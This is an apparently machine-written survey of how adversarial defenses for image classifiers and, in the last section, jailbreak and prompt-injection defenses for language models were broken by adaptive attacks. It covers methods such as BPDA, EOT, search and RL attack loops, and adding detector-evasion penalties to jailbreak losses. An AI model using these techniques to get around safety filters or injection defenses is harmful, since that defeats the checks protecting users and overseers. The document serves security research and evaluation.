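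Some defenses had learned to recognize weak attacks. One, a second neural network attached to the inner layers of a CIFAR-10 classifier, caught 99% of examples from two simple attacks. Carlini and Wagner tested it against the attack from the distillation work, which was not designed to avoid detection. The best version they could train caught 81% of those examples and raised false alarms on 28% of clean pictures.

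Another detector relied on an accident of the data. It used principal component analysis, which re-describes each picture as a sum of standard patterns, ordered from most to least variation across the dataset. On MNIST, adversarial examples used the last patterns much more than natural digits did. Carlini and Wagner traced this to the border of the picture. MNIST digits sit in the middle of a frame, so the border pixels are almost always zero, and the last patterns consist mostly of those pixels. Existing attacks happened to put faint non-zero values there. An attacker can remove this difference by leaving the border unchanged. The difference also disappeared on CIFAR-10, whose photographs have no blank border.

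Training the detector on a strong attack didn't solve the problem. Two schemes trained a network to recognize attacked digits, one by adding an "attack" label to the classifier and the other by building a separate detector. After training on the strong attack, they caught 98.5% and 98% of new examples from it. Carlini and Wagner then merged the classifier and the separate detector into a single function with one extra label:

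G(x)ᵢ = Z_F(x)ᵢ for each of the N real labels,
G(x)_N+1 = (Z_D(x) + 1) · maxⱼ Z_F(x)ⱼ.

Z_F contains the classifier's logits, and Z_D is the detector's score, which is positive when it raises an alarm. G outputs the extra label when the score is positive and the classifier's label when it is negative. So a picture that G assigns the attacker's chosen label has fooled both networks. Carlini and Wagner ran their usual attack on G, and it succeeded every time. The detector had learned to recognize adversarial pictures that weren't made to evade it.

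The table gives results for eight of the ten schemes. "Distortion" is the increase over an undefended network.

| What the scheme examines | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Output of a trained detector or an extra label (three schemes) | Evaded every time, with 10% to 13% more distortion | Evaded with at most 34% more distortion |
| Principal components of the picture | Evaded by leaving the last components unchanged | No difference to detect |
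| Principal components of inner layers | Caught 62% of attacks that made no attempt to hide, with 37% false alarms | Caught 56%, with 40% false alarms |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of pictures | Missed a set of 100 attacked pictures | Missed a set of 10,000 |
| How typical the last hidden layer's values are | Evaded with 86% more distortion, which people begin to notice | Attacked pictures looked more typical than the originals 80% of the time |
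| Disagreement among randomized runs | Evaded 98% of the time, with 80% more distortion | Evaded with about five times the distortion, still invisible |

The other two schemes changed the input instead of trying to detect attacks. One blurred the image, but an attacker who accounted for the blur when computing the attack needed no extra distortion. The other reduced MNIST digits to their first 25 principal components. This made one small network nearly three times harder to attack, but it was still less robust than almost any standard, undefended convolutional network, the usual type for images.

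The randomized scheme was the hardest to beat, and the only one of the ten that Carlini and Wagner considered not completely broken. It runs the classifier 30 times, switching off a different random set of neurons each time (dropout), and rejects a picture if the answers vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first tried a merged function like G, and the scheme still detected 60% of the attacks. An evaluator who stopped there could have reported a fairly successful defense. But they worked out that the variation depended on probabilities, which range over many orders of magnitude, so no single value of the constant c worked throughout the search. Their second attack fixed several dropout patterns in advance and used the sum of the resulting networks' losses to look for a picture that fooled them all at once. It succeeded 98% of the time.

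### Nine defenses from one conference

The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine-learning conferences, accepted a new group of defenses for 2018. Athalye and colleagues examined the nine that claimed to withstand an attacker with full access but did not offer a mathematical proof. Seven depended on gradient masking. Unlike the masking that one-step adversarial training produces by accident, this masking came from the design of the defense, and Athalye and colleagues distinguish three ways it can happen:

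- **Shattered gradients.** The defense includes a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding, or one that is numerically unstable. The computed gradient is missing or wrong.
- **Stochastic gradients.** The defense makes random choices each time it runs. A gradient computed for one set of choices may point the wrong way for the next.
- **Vanishing or exploding gradients.** The defense runs a long chain of computations before classifying, often a loop that feeds a network's output back into it. Multiplying derivatives along the chain gives numbers too small or too large to use.

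The last column of the table shows robust accuracy under the attacks that Athalye and colleagues built.

| Defense | How it works | Masking | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Input transformations | Crops, compresses or rebuilds the picture | Shattered | ImageNet | 0% |
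| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Flags pictures by the distances to their nearest neighbors inside the network | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Switches off neurons at random | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Changes the picture's size and position at random | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Moves the picture toward what an image-generating model considers likely | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
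| Defense-GAN | Replaces the picture with a close match from an image generator | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | Trains on multi-step attacks | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | Trains partly on attacks computed on an earlier network | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Each attack stayed within the limits of the defense's own threat model, so the rows are not a ranking. For example, the attack on cascade adversarial training could change each pixel by at most 0.015, about half the 0.031 allowed in the other CIFAR-10 rows.

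### Replacing the step that has no gradient

Many of these defenses clean up the image with a function g before passing it to an ordinary classifier f. If g rounds pixel values, its output is constant except where it jumps from one rounded value to the next, so the attacker's gradient is zero almost everywhere, although f is as vulnerable as before.

Athalye and colleagues got around this with backward pass differentiable approximation, or BPDA. Computing a gradient takes a forward pass, which runs the picture through the network, and a backward pass, which multiplies derivatives from the output back to the input. BPDA changes only the second:

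1. Run the current picture x̂ through the real defense to get g(x̂), then through the classifier.
2. On the way back, replace g with a smooth function that behaves similarly. A clean-up step is supposed to leave the picture nearly unchanged, so g(x) ≈ x, and the simplest replacement is the identity function, whose derivative is 1.
3. Use the resulting approximate gradient, ∇ₓ f(g(x)) at x = x̂ ≈ ∇ₓ f(x) at x = g(x̂).
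4. Move the original picture a small step in that direction, keep it within the allowed limit, and repeat.

Each step is slightly inaccurate, so the attack needs more steps, but the errors mostly average out. The forward pass has to use the real defense. When Athalye and colleagues used the smooth function in both passes, the attack became much weaker against thermometer encoding and failed completely against PixelDefend.

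PixelDefend's designers dismissed an attack on the whole system as too hard because of vanishing gradients and the amount of computation required. BPDA with the identity function later reduced the defense's accuracy from a reported 46% to 9%.

Thermometer encoding with ten levels turns a pixel value of 0.66 into 1111110000, where position k is 1 if the value is above k/10. Athalye and colleagues replaced each sudden jump from 0 to 1 with a ramp, min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1), on the backward pass. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0%, from the 50% that the defense's designers had reported under their own attack.

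The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. Under BPDA, accuracy fell to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training alone. They had trained the network against their own, weaker attack, which did not prepare it for BPDA.

### Averaging over the randomness

Random resizing and padding enlarges a picture 299 pixels wide to a random width of up to 330 and places it at a random position in a frame 331 pixels wide. That gives 12,528 combinations of size and position. The designers tested an attack on a small, fixed selection of them, which left the classifier with 32.8% accuracy. They considered an attack on many more combinations computationally impossible.

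An attacker doesn't need to try them all. Expectation over transformation, or EOT, looks for a picture that fools the classifier on average over the random choices. If R is the distribution of random transformations t, then

∇ₓ E_t∼R [ f(t(x)) ] = E_t∼R [ ∇ₓ f(t(x)) ] ≈ (1/k) Σⱼ ∇ₓ f(tⱼ(x)).

The gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, and a sample estimates an average well. The attack proceeds as follows:

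1. Draw k random transformations, just as the defense would.
2. Compute the gradient for each one separately.
3. Average them and move the picture a small step in that direction.
4. Draw new transformations and repeat.

Drawing new transformations each time matters because the designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed selection. EOT reduced the classifier's accuracy to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in all ten runs.

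An attacker can also combine the two techniques. One of the input transformations rebuilds the picture from patches of clean photographs, a step that is random and non-differentiable. Its designers reported more than 60% accuracy for their strongest versions and attributed this to the attacker not knowing the random choices in advance. Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to 0% by averaging over the randomness and using the identity function on the backward pass.

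Averaging ten gradients per step seemed to be enough to defeat stochastic activation pruning. But in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, Carlini (2020) reported that he had reimplemented the defense incorrectly and that the original attack failed on a correct version. A slightly modified attack that added BPDA cut accuracy to 0.1%, so the defense still failed. But the published evidence against it had been wrong for two years, so claims that a defense fails should be checked too.

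### The partial break, and the two defenses that held

Defense-GAN was the only one of the seven that Athalye and colleagues could not fully defeat. It searches for the generator input z whose image G(z) is closest to the input image, then classifies G(z) instead. The researchers avoided differentiating through this search by looking for adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect search would leave unchanged. They found one every time, with about 1.5 times the usual distortion. But the real search is imperfect and changed those images slightly, which was enough to make the attack fail. Attacking the actual system with BPDA succeeded only 45% of the time. Much of Defense-GAN's remaining protection therefore came from an unintended error in its search.

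The neighbor-distance detector failed differently. Its designers did not intend it as a defense, but they had tried an adaptive attack against it. The attack added a term to the loss to avoid detection, and it never succeeded. Athalye and colleagues found that the gradient of this term was misleading, because a picture's nearest neighbors change as the attack alters the picture. They dropped the term and made adversarial examples that the classifier got wrong with high confidence. The detector passed 97% of these as harmless, compared with 98% of unmodified pictures.

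Adversarial training by Mądry and colleagues performed about as well as they had reported, keeping 47% accuracy under the new attacks. The defense adds nothing to the classifier that could block a gradient, and the attack used in training already followed the gradients well, so Athalye and colleagues had no hidden gradient to recover. They noted that the method was hard to apply to ImageNet.

Cascade adversarial training also held up to its claim, with 15% accuracy under attack against a reported 16%. The claim was accurate because the designers had run a strong attack themselves and reported the poor result. The defense was still weak, since the network trained by Mądry and colleagues kept more than 70% accuracy at the same perturbation limit.

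Image classifiers are still vulnerable, and so are the larger systems that now contain them. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered pictures using ordinary projected gradient descent on publicly available image models. They then showed the pictures to commercial vision-language models whose weights they could not access, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. In hundreds of attempts to make six models misidentify people or let through sexual content, they succeeded between 22% and 100% of the time, depending on the model and the task.

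## Why did defenses still fail after their authors began testing adaptive attacks?

Few papers proposing defenses for image classifiers included an adaptive attack in 2017, but about a third did in 2018 and nearly all did in 2020. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr and colleagues attacked thirteen of the newer defenses again and found that all were weaker than their designers had reported.

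Tramèr and colleagues chose defenses that had appeared at ICLR, ICML or NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences, and that each illustrated a distinct idea. If two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. Because the sample wasn't random, it doesn't give a failure rate for the whole field. They reported results for every defense they had initially selected, and they attacked each one under the threat model for which its designers had claimed robustness. The designers of twelve of the thirteen defenses confirmed the results.

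"Nearly all" also slightly overstates the count, since the study itself describes three of the thirteen papers as having no adaptive test. The more interesting failures are those of defenses whose designers had seriously tried to break them.

Tramèr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the original tests were good enough, and did not try to push every defense's accuracy to 0%. They leave open whether the underlying techniques have merit. Their attacks used only tools that other researchers had already published, so the defenses' designers could have run the same attacks.

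### Three defenses and how they broke

k-Winners-Take-All hides its gradients on purpose. In the version that Tramèr and colleagues attacked, each layer of the network keeps the largest tenth of its outputs and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture alters which outputs survive, so the loss jumps from one plateau to another. The gradient describes only the plateau that the picture is on.

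The designers ran gradient attacks with 20 to 40 steps, and also computed attacks on a separately trained copy of the network. They considered attacks from the copy the strongest available without gradients. But two networks with the same design can differ a lot internally, so attacks computed on one often work poorly on the other.

Tramèr and colleagues first tried 400 ordinary steps, but the loss jumped around and the attack succeeded mostly by chance. They then smoothed the loss by estimating the average gradient around the image from 20,000 random perturbations. After 100 steps of this attack, accuracy fell from a reported 13.1% to 0%. The accuracy of a version with adversarial training fell from 50.0% to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone gives a network of this design more than 40% accuracy, so adding k-Winners-Take-All made the adversarially trained network much less robust.

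The Odds are Odd is a detector based on the idea that adversarial examples are fragile. If y is the predicted label, i is any other label and z stands for the logits, the detector adds random noise δ to the picture x and computes

E_δ [ z(x+δ)ᵢ − z(x+δ)_y ] + [ z(x)_y − z(x)ᵢ ].

The detector rejects the picture if this sum is too large for any i. The first term is large if noise often changes the label, and the second is large if the classifier is unusually confident without noise. The designers reported that the detector caught 71.4% of attacks on CIFAR-10.

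The defense's original evaluation used an attack with EOT, which averages gradients over a defense's random choices. This attack produced adversarial examples that were more resistant to noise, which lowered the first term. But it still pushed the classifier toward extreme confidence in the wrong label, so the defense could detect it from the second term.

Tramèr and colleagues changed the goal of the attack. They picked an ordinary picture xₜ from another class and looked for a small change that would give the attacked picture x′ the same logits, by minimizing

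‖z(x′) − z(xₜ)‖².

This fooled the classifier every time. The detector caught 17% of the attacks when it used one source of noise and 10% when it used ten. Once they applied EOT to this new objective, the detector caught none, fewer than the clean pictures it rejects by mistake. The designers had used EOT, which was the right way to handle the randomness, with the wrong objective.

ME-Net drops random pixels from a picture, reconstructs it from the rest and classifies the result. Athalye and colleagues had already broken a similar defense by combining EOT with BPDA, which substitutes a usable gradient for a step that has none. ME-Net's designers tested their defense with BPDA but not EOT. They restarted their attack from several random points, but each step followed a gradient computed for a single random choice of pixels.

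Tramèr and colleagues reproduced this attack and got about the same accuracy as the designers, 35% for the ordinary version and 50% with adversarial training. When they averaged 40 gradients at each step, accuracy fell to 15% and 32%. The designers had also built two attacks specifically for ME-Net, and both did worse than BPDA. An attack tailored to a defense should beat a general one, so these results were a reason to look for stronger attacks.

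### What the stronger attacks had in common

Tramèr and colleagues identified seven recurring themes. The table gives an example of each.

| Theme | Defense | Original test | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the attack simple | Turning a Weakness into a Strength, a detector | Combined four loss terms | Used a standard attack and a binary search; accuracy fell to 0%, with no detections |
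| Attack the whole defense | Mixup Inference, which blends the input with other pictures | Averaged several separately computed attacks | Included the blending in every step; accuracy fell from about 57% to 43.9%, against 42.5% with no blending |
| Target the parts that matter | A generative classifier, which scores each label with four terms | Ran standard attacks on the full score | Attacked the one term that mattered; accuracy fell below 5% |
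| Choose an objective that is easy to optimize | Rethinking Softmax Cross Entropy, which assigns the label with the nearest target point | Used the standard loss; 24% accuracy | Moved the input toward a wrong target point; below 0.5% |
| Make sure a higher loss means a stronger attack | Asymmetrical Adversarial Training, with one detector per label | Rewarded fooling the wrong detector; 30% accuracy | Rewarded fooling the detector that decides; 11% |
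| Try several optimizers | Ensemble Diversity, a group of networks trained to differ | Ran similar attacks for 10 steps; 48.4% accuracy | Ran longer attacks and one of a different kind; 0% |
| Train only against strong attacks | ME-Net with adversarial training | Trained and tested without averaging gradients; 50% accuracy | Averaged 40 gradients per step; 32% |

Simplicity matters partly because a simple attack is easier to debug. Turning a Weakness into a Strength rejects a picture if random noise changes the classifier's output too much, or if the picture is too hard to turn into an adversarial example. Its designers tested it with an attack that used a four-term loss to fool the classifier and pass both tests at once. Tramèr and colleagues suspected that the first term outweighed the others. They also found that the designers' code omitted a standard step that keeps gradient updates the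 same size. In their own attack, they made a high-confidence adversarial example, then searched along the line between it and the original picture for a point that passed both tests.

Other designers had stopped testing too early. For Ensemble Diversity, tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%. Repeating the attack three times lowered it to 7%. An attack that starts from a badly distorted picture and works back toward the original succeeded on the remaining images. The original paper listed many attacks, but three of them were so similar that if one failed, the others probably would too.

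These themes aren't strict rules. Against EMPIR, which takes a majority vote among three networks, Tramèr and colleagues knowingly used a loss that didn't match the voting rule, and still cut accuracy to 1.5%. They also warn against using their attacks as templates. For any given attack, someone can build a weak defense that stops it, so surviving an attack designed for another defense is only a basic check.

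*TARO* (2026) gives a recent example, covering defenses that clean up a picture with a diffusion model, an image generator that works by removing noise. Under DiffBreak, an attack designed for these defenses, two standard versions had 0.0% accuracy, while TARO's own version did much better. But DiffBreak came out before TARO, so it isn't strictly adaptive against TARO, and the test used only 64 pictures.

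Even a broad search can miss the attack that works. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) discusses NegLS, a defense against attackers who try to reconstruct private training data from a model. An earlier evaluation covered different loss functions and a higher learning rate for the attack, but not the combination of the higher rate and one particular loss that exposed the defense's weakness.

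### When a higher loss is not a better attack

An attack maximizes a loss that is only a proxy for the attacker's real goal. Tramèr and colleagues call a loss consistent if a higher value always means a stronger attack. If the loss is inconsistent, an attacker could find its exact maximum and still fail. This problem is separate from gradient masking, which makes the maximum hard to find.

Asymmetrical Adversarial Training had this problem, even though its design was simple and its designers "seemed to have done everything right". Tramèr and colleagues initially expected it to withstand their attacks. In one version, an ordinary classifier chooses a label, and a detector for that label then accepts or rejects the picture. If hᵢ is the score of the detector for label i and y is the true label, the designers' attack first fooled the classifier and then maximized

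maxᵢ≠y hᵢ(x′).

Suppose the classifier now labels a picture of a cat "truck". The attack can raise this loss by fooling the "ship" detector, even though the "truck" detector still rejects the picture. Tramèr and colleagues instead chose a target label t, pushed the classifier toward t and then raised hₜ. They repeated this for every wrong label and kept the best result. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, accuracy fell from 30% to 11%.

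Another version of the defense has no separate classifier and uses the label with the highest detector score. The loss in the designers' own attack could rise if every score went up by the same amount, which leaves the label unchanged. An attack with a better loss cut accuracy from 55% to 37%. Tramèr and colleagues doubted they could lower it much further, since more steps and restarts changed it by only about 1 percentage point.

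A defense called DUCAT later benefited from a similar mismatch, as Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, discovered. For a task with K labels, DUCAT adds K dummy labels, one for each real label. Training steers attacked pictures of a cat toward "dummy cat", which the system then converts back to "cat". A standard attack tries to make

maxᵢ≠y zᵢ − z_y > 0,

where z again stands for the logits. It can achieve this by raising the score for "dummy cat", although the final answer is still correct. A successful attack needs

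maxᵢ∉{y, y+K} zᵢ − max(z_y, z_y+K) > 0,

so some other label has to beat both "cat" and "dummy cat". DAWA pushes both scores down and puts more weight on whichever is higher.

The DUCAT defense, combined with adversarial training, had 58.61% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, a standard suite of attacks that used 4,900 steps. The DAWA attack cut accuracy to 32.01% in 100 steps, and an extended version cut it to 29.52% in 1,000. DAWA had surpassed AutoAttack's result by its third step, so AutoAttack was weaker because of its objective, not a lack of computing power.

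### The honeypot defense

Many detectors require an attacker to fool the classifier and evade detection at the same time. *Gotta Catch 'Em All* (2019) proposed a defense of this kind. The defender plants backdoors in the classifier as bait, so that an attacker following the gradient finds one of them instead of a natural weakness. Each backdoor produces a recognizable pattern, called its signature, in the network's inner layers, and the detector rejects any picture that produces a similar pattern.

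The designers measured detection by AUC, the probability that the detector gives a random attacked picture a higher suspicion score than a random clean one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. They reported an AUC of at least 0.97 against existing attacks and 0.76 against adaptive attacks that could change the picture 6.3 times as much.

Carlini (2020), in *A Partial Break of the Honeypots Defense to Catch Adversarial Attacks*, started with a standard loss that combines both conditions:

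L(f(x+δ), y) − λ · sim(h(x+δ), φ).

Here δ is the change to the picture, L is high when the classifier f is wrong, and the second term measures how closely the inner-layer values h match the signature φ. The constant λ sets the balance between the two terms. Carlini tuned it by hand and found that 5 was too low, 10 was too high and 8 worked. The AUC fell to 0.46, slightly worse than guessing. The designers had tried the same loss without success, and Carlini could not explain why it had failed for them.

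He then made the attack pursue the two goals separately. Each step tries to fool the classifier if it is still right, or to evade the detector if the classifier is already wrong. The two kinds of step often undo each other, so when the attack targets the classifier, it removes the part of the step that would affect the detector. This reduced the AUC to 0.02, and the detector caught none of the attacks at a false-alarm rate of 10%.

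Carlini recorded the whole process, which took two and a half hours from first opening the code. He wrote that the attacks in the thirteen-defense study had taken about as long. He called the result a partial break because the designers had since added randomness and used more layers in response, and he did not test the new version.

Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, attacked a randomized version of the detector. Its designers had reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time. With the same limit on changes to the picture and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the new attack succeeded every time. It succeeded 93% of the time even when the detector was strict enough to reject half of all clean pictures.

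Bryniarski and colleagues attribute the failure of earlier attacks to "perturbation waste", or using the limited change to an image on a condition the image already meets. A single weight λ in the loss may not prevent this, because the right balance can shift during the search. Their method also defeated three other detectors that nobody had broken. The failure of an attack that uses a weighted loss is therefore weak evidence that a detector works.

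### Sabre

Testing against adaptive attacks was normal by 2020, but not universal. Sabre, a defense that filters an image before classifying it, appeared at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer security conference. Its designers described it as almost as robust to adaptive attacks as to weak ones, but Carlini (2024) reports in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* that they had not designed any attack against Sabre itself.

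Some published results could not have come from a correct test. Sabre had 92.66% accuracy when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is enough to turn every picture the same solid gray. The designers replied, correctly, that an attack method might not find such a change, but this means the figure measured the weakness of the attack.

Carlini broke the code by changing one line. The designers released three revised versions, and he broke each of those as well:

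| Version | Why the original attack failed | Carlini's change | CIFAR-10 accuracy afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | BPDA replaced a useful gradient with a poor one | Removed BPDA | 0% |
| Second | A faulty rounding function made gradients point the wrong way | Added BPDA around the rounding | 0%, on a model Carlini trained |
| Third | Rounding made the gradient zero | Skipped the rounding while computing the attack | 0% |
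| Fourth | Following the gradient raised accuracy, for unknown reasons | Reversed the direction of each step | 4% |

On MNIST, attacks on the second version succeeded only 21% of the time. But that version rounded every pixel to black or white, and earlier work had measured an attack success rate of 13% against that kind of rounding alone.

Sabre's designers had repeatedly described it as fully differentiable, as if that ruled out gradient masking. The second version had a gradient almost everywhere, but the gradient pointed away from adversarial examples. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) also found strong gradient masking in fully differentiable networks, so a defense can be differentiable and still have gradients that are useless to an attacker.

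Sabre's designers and Carlini disagreed partly over the meaning of "adaptive attacks." The designers said they meant choosing the best of several existing attacks for each picture, and that attacks designed specifically against Sabre were outside the paper's scope. Carlini objected that the paper had never stated this definition. The designers had also compared Sabre with ME-Net, a similar defense that they knew other researchers had broken, but had not tried the attack that broke ME-Net on Sabre.

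### Does a broken defense refute the idea behind it?

Like Carlini's test of stochastic activation pruning, an attack on a 2024 defense called Ensemble Everything Everywhere was faulty. The defense combines predictions from a network's inner layers, using noisy copies of the picture at several resolutions. Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues initially reported in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (2024) that they had reduced its accuracy to almost zero. Fort, who had helped design the defense, found in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) that their code broke its own limit. The attack was supposed to change each pixel by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255, but the code measured the change from the previous round's result instead of the original picture, so the total could reach 160 over 20 rounds.

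The attackers acknowledged and corrected the error. The revised attack in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* stayed within the limit and cut accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes. Fort measured more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 for a larger version of the defense, though he called the figure preliminary. Under the corrected attack, the defense kept some robustness, but far less than its designers had first reported.

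Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues also wrote that the ideas behind the defense had some merit, and that failed ideas can be worth revisiting. This is a fair point about ideas, but it doesn't make a published robustness figure valid. Tramèr and colleagues say that anyone who claims a better version works should have to show it with a strong adaptive test. In his paper on honeypots, Carlini adds that breaking a defense can teach researchers a lot if it takes a new kind of attack, but much less if ordinary gradient descent is enough.

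When Tramèr and colleagues removed ME-Net's random pixel-dropping step and attacked the classifier alone, they couldn't get its accuracy below 10%. The classifier was trained in the ordinary way on reconstructed images, without adversarial examples, and an ordinary classifier would usually fall to about zero. The ME-Net paper had suggested that training on these images would make the network somewhat more robust. That seems to be right, though the effect was much smaller than the 35% the paper reported for the whole defense.

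## Have defenses for language models repeated the pattern?

Defenses against jailbreaks (attacks by the user) and prompt injections (attacks by an outsider) have mostly repeated the history of defenses for image classifiers, with attack success rates (ASR) near zero on known attacks but far higher once someone attacked the defense itself.

Early evidence came from jailbreaks. In 2024, *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* combined a prompt template, sometimes adjusted to the model, with a random search for a short piece of added text that made the model more likely to reply with a word such as "Sure". With GPT-4 judging the answers, the ASR was 100% on GPT-4o, Llama-3-Instruct-8B and about ten other models. These models included R2D2, whose developers had adversarially trained it against GCG, the best-known gradient attack on language models. In 2025, *Adaptive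 Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, by Zhan, Fang and colleagues, designed attacks for eight defenses of AI agents and bypassed all eight, with an ASR above 50% each time.

### Twelve defenses and one attack loop

Nasr and colleagues ran the broadest study. They first published it in October 2025 and later presented it at USENIX Security 2026, a computer security conference. They chose 12 defenses that work in different ways and attacked each with the methods they thought most likely to succeed.

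They considered three levels of access: white-box, black-box with the model's output probabilities, and black-box with only the final text. At every level, they assumed plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defense works, not how much computation it takes to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of processors can break in 24 hours does not get its security from computational difficulty the way encryption does.

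All their attacks follow the same loop:

1. Propose one or more candidate prompts.
2. Score them by running them against the defended system.
3. Select the most promising ones.
4. Update the attack using what the scores revealed, and repeat.

The four families of attack carry out these steps differently. The gradient attack, GCG, estimates which token changes would bring the model closer to a harmful answer, where a token is a word or piece of a word. In the reinforcement-learning (RL) attack, a language model with no safety training makes five attempts in a row, seeing the reply and a score after each. After 32 such sessions, training adjusts the attacking model's weights to favor the kinds of attempts that scored well. Nasr and colleagues also gave this model the methods section of the paper describing the defense, which makes the attack adaptive as well as iterative.

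The search attack keeps a database of earlier attempts and uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to improve a selection of them. A separate model rates each result from 1 to 10, and the search stops after 800 queries.

For the human attack, Nasr and colleagues held an online contest with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's reasoning and actions as it read their text, and they beat every challenge without knowing whether a defense was in place.

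### Prompts, training and filters

Three of the defenses change only the prompt. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted text from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. On AgentDojo, the benchmark of office-style tasks, the stock attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these two defenses, while the search attack succeeded at least 95% of the time on most of the models tested. The third defense, RPO, adds a prompt optimized against known jailbreaks. The RL attack succeeded against it 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%.

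The attacks that beat these prompts looked much like the ones that worked on undefended models. In the contest, Spotlighting sometimes seemed to make attacks more successful. On the same task, 28.8% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash without a defense and 43.7% with Spotlighting. For Grok 4, the rate fell from 10.9% to 2.7%. Participants differed in skill and effort, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the defense, but they aren't evidence of reliable protection either.

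Three other defenses train the model on attacks. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from a reported 2% with AgentDojo's stock injections to 96% with the search attack. The RL attack succeeded every time against StruQ, which trains a model to ignore injected instructions, and against Circuit Breakers, which targets jailbreaks. Nasr and colleagues compare these results with the failure of image classifiers trained on weak or precomputed attacks.

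The next four are filters, which block text that looks malicious. Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small language models trained on known attacks, and Model Armor is a commercial product from Google. The search attack had access to each filter's verdict and confidence score. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the protected model, its ASR was 71% against PIGuard and at least 90% against the other three. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, so a filter strict enough to catch them would also block a lot of legitimate text.

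A 2026 paper on jailbreak detectors explains why an unmodified gradient attack can make a filter look good. The usual attack on a harmful request x searches for added text S that minimizes

L_adv(S) = −Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, S, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁),

where y* is a compliant opening that the attacker wants the model to write, and y*ₜ is its t-th token. As *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) points out, minimizing this loss alone produces improbable text and unusual activity inside the model, both of which detectors catch easily. When the loss also included a penalty for whatever the particular detector looks for, the share of attacks that existing detectors caught fell to near zero. The same change had defeated the detectors for image classifiers.

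The last two of the 12 defenses, Data Sentinel and MELON, depend on the attacker not knowing a secret, and they failed as well.

### How far the numbers can be compared

Nasr and colleagues warn against ranking the 12 defenses by these results, because they followed each defense's original evaluation, so the benchmarks, goals and attacks differed. Their results on AgentDojo are easier to compare because they ran the same search attack on the same 80 scenarios, each pairing a user's task with a malicious one. The table also shows how many ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

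| Defense | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Stock attack ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack ASR, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack ASR, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
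| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

The choice of model often matters more than the defense. The stock attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so any defense tested on that model with stock attacks would have looked perfect. The search attack broke the undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios. The 1% figure for Spotlighting has a similar explanation, since it comes from a test on MetaSecAlign, which already resisted the stock attack. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, Spotlighting lowered the stock attack's success rate by only 2 percentage points.

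The widely quoted result, an attack success rate above 90% for most of the 12 defenses, doesn't hold for every model. With GPT-5 Mini, the search attack's success rate on AgentDojo ranged from 47% to 81%. Nasr and colleagues expect that running more searches in parallel would raise these figures, but they didn't test this. The figure for Protect AI is also not quite comparable with the others, because they excluded some malicious tasks that the filter had made impossible.

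PIGuard did best on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. In scenarios where the search succeeded, the median number of queries an attack needed also rose, from 13 without a defense to 46 with PIGuard.

### Why language models are harder to test

Language has no equivalent of the limit ε on each pixel, because there is no accepted measure of how close two injections are. Gradients are also less useful, because an attacker can't change a token by a tiny amount, as with a pixel value, but must replace it with a different one, and a small change in wording can alter the model's behavior unpredictably. GCG typically takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimize about 20 tokens. Nasr and colleagues used it against only one defense, RPO, and consider current gradient attacks on language models unreliable.

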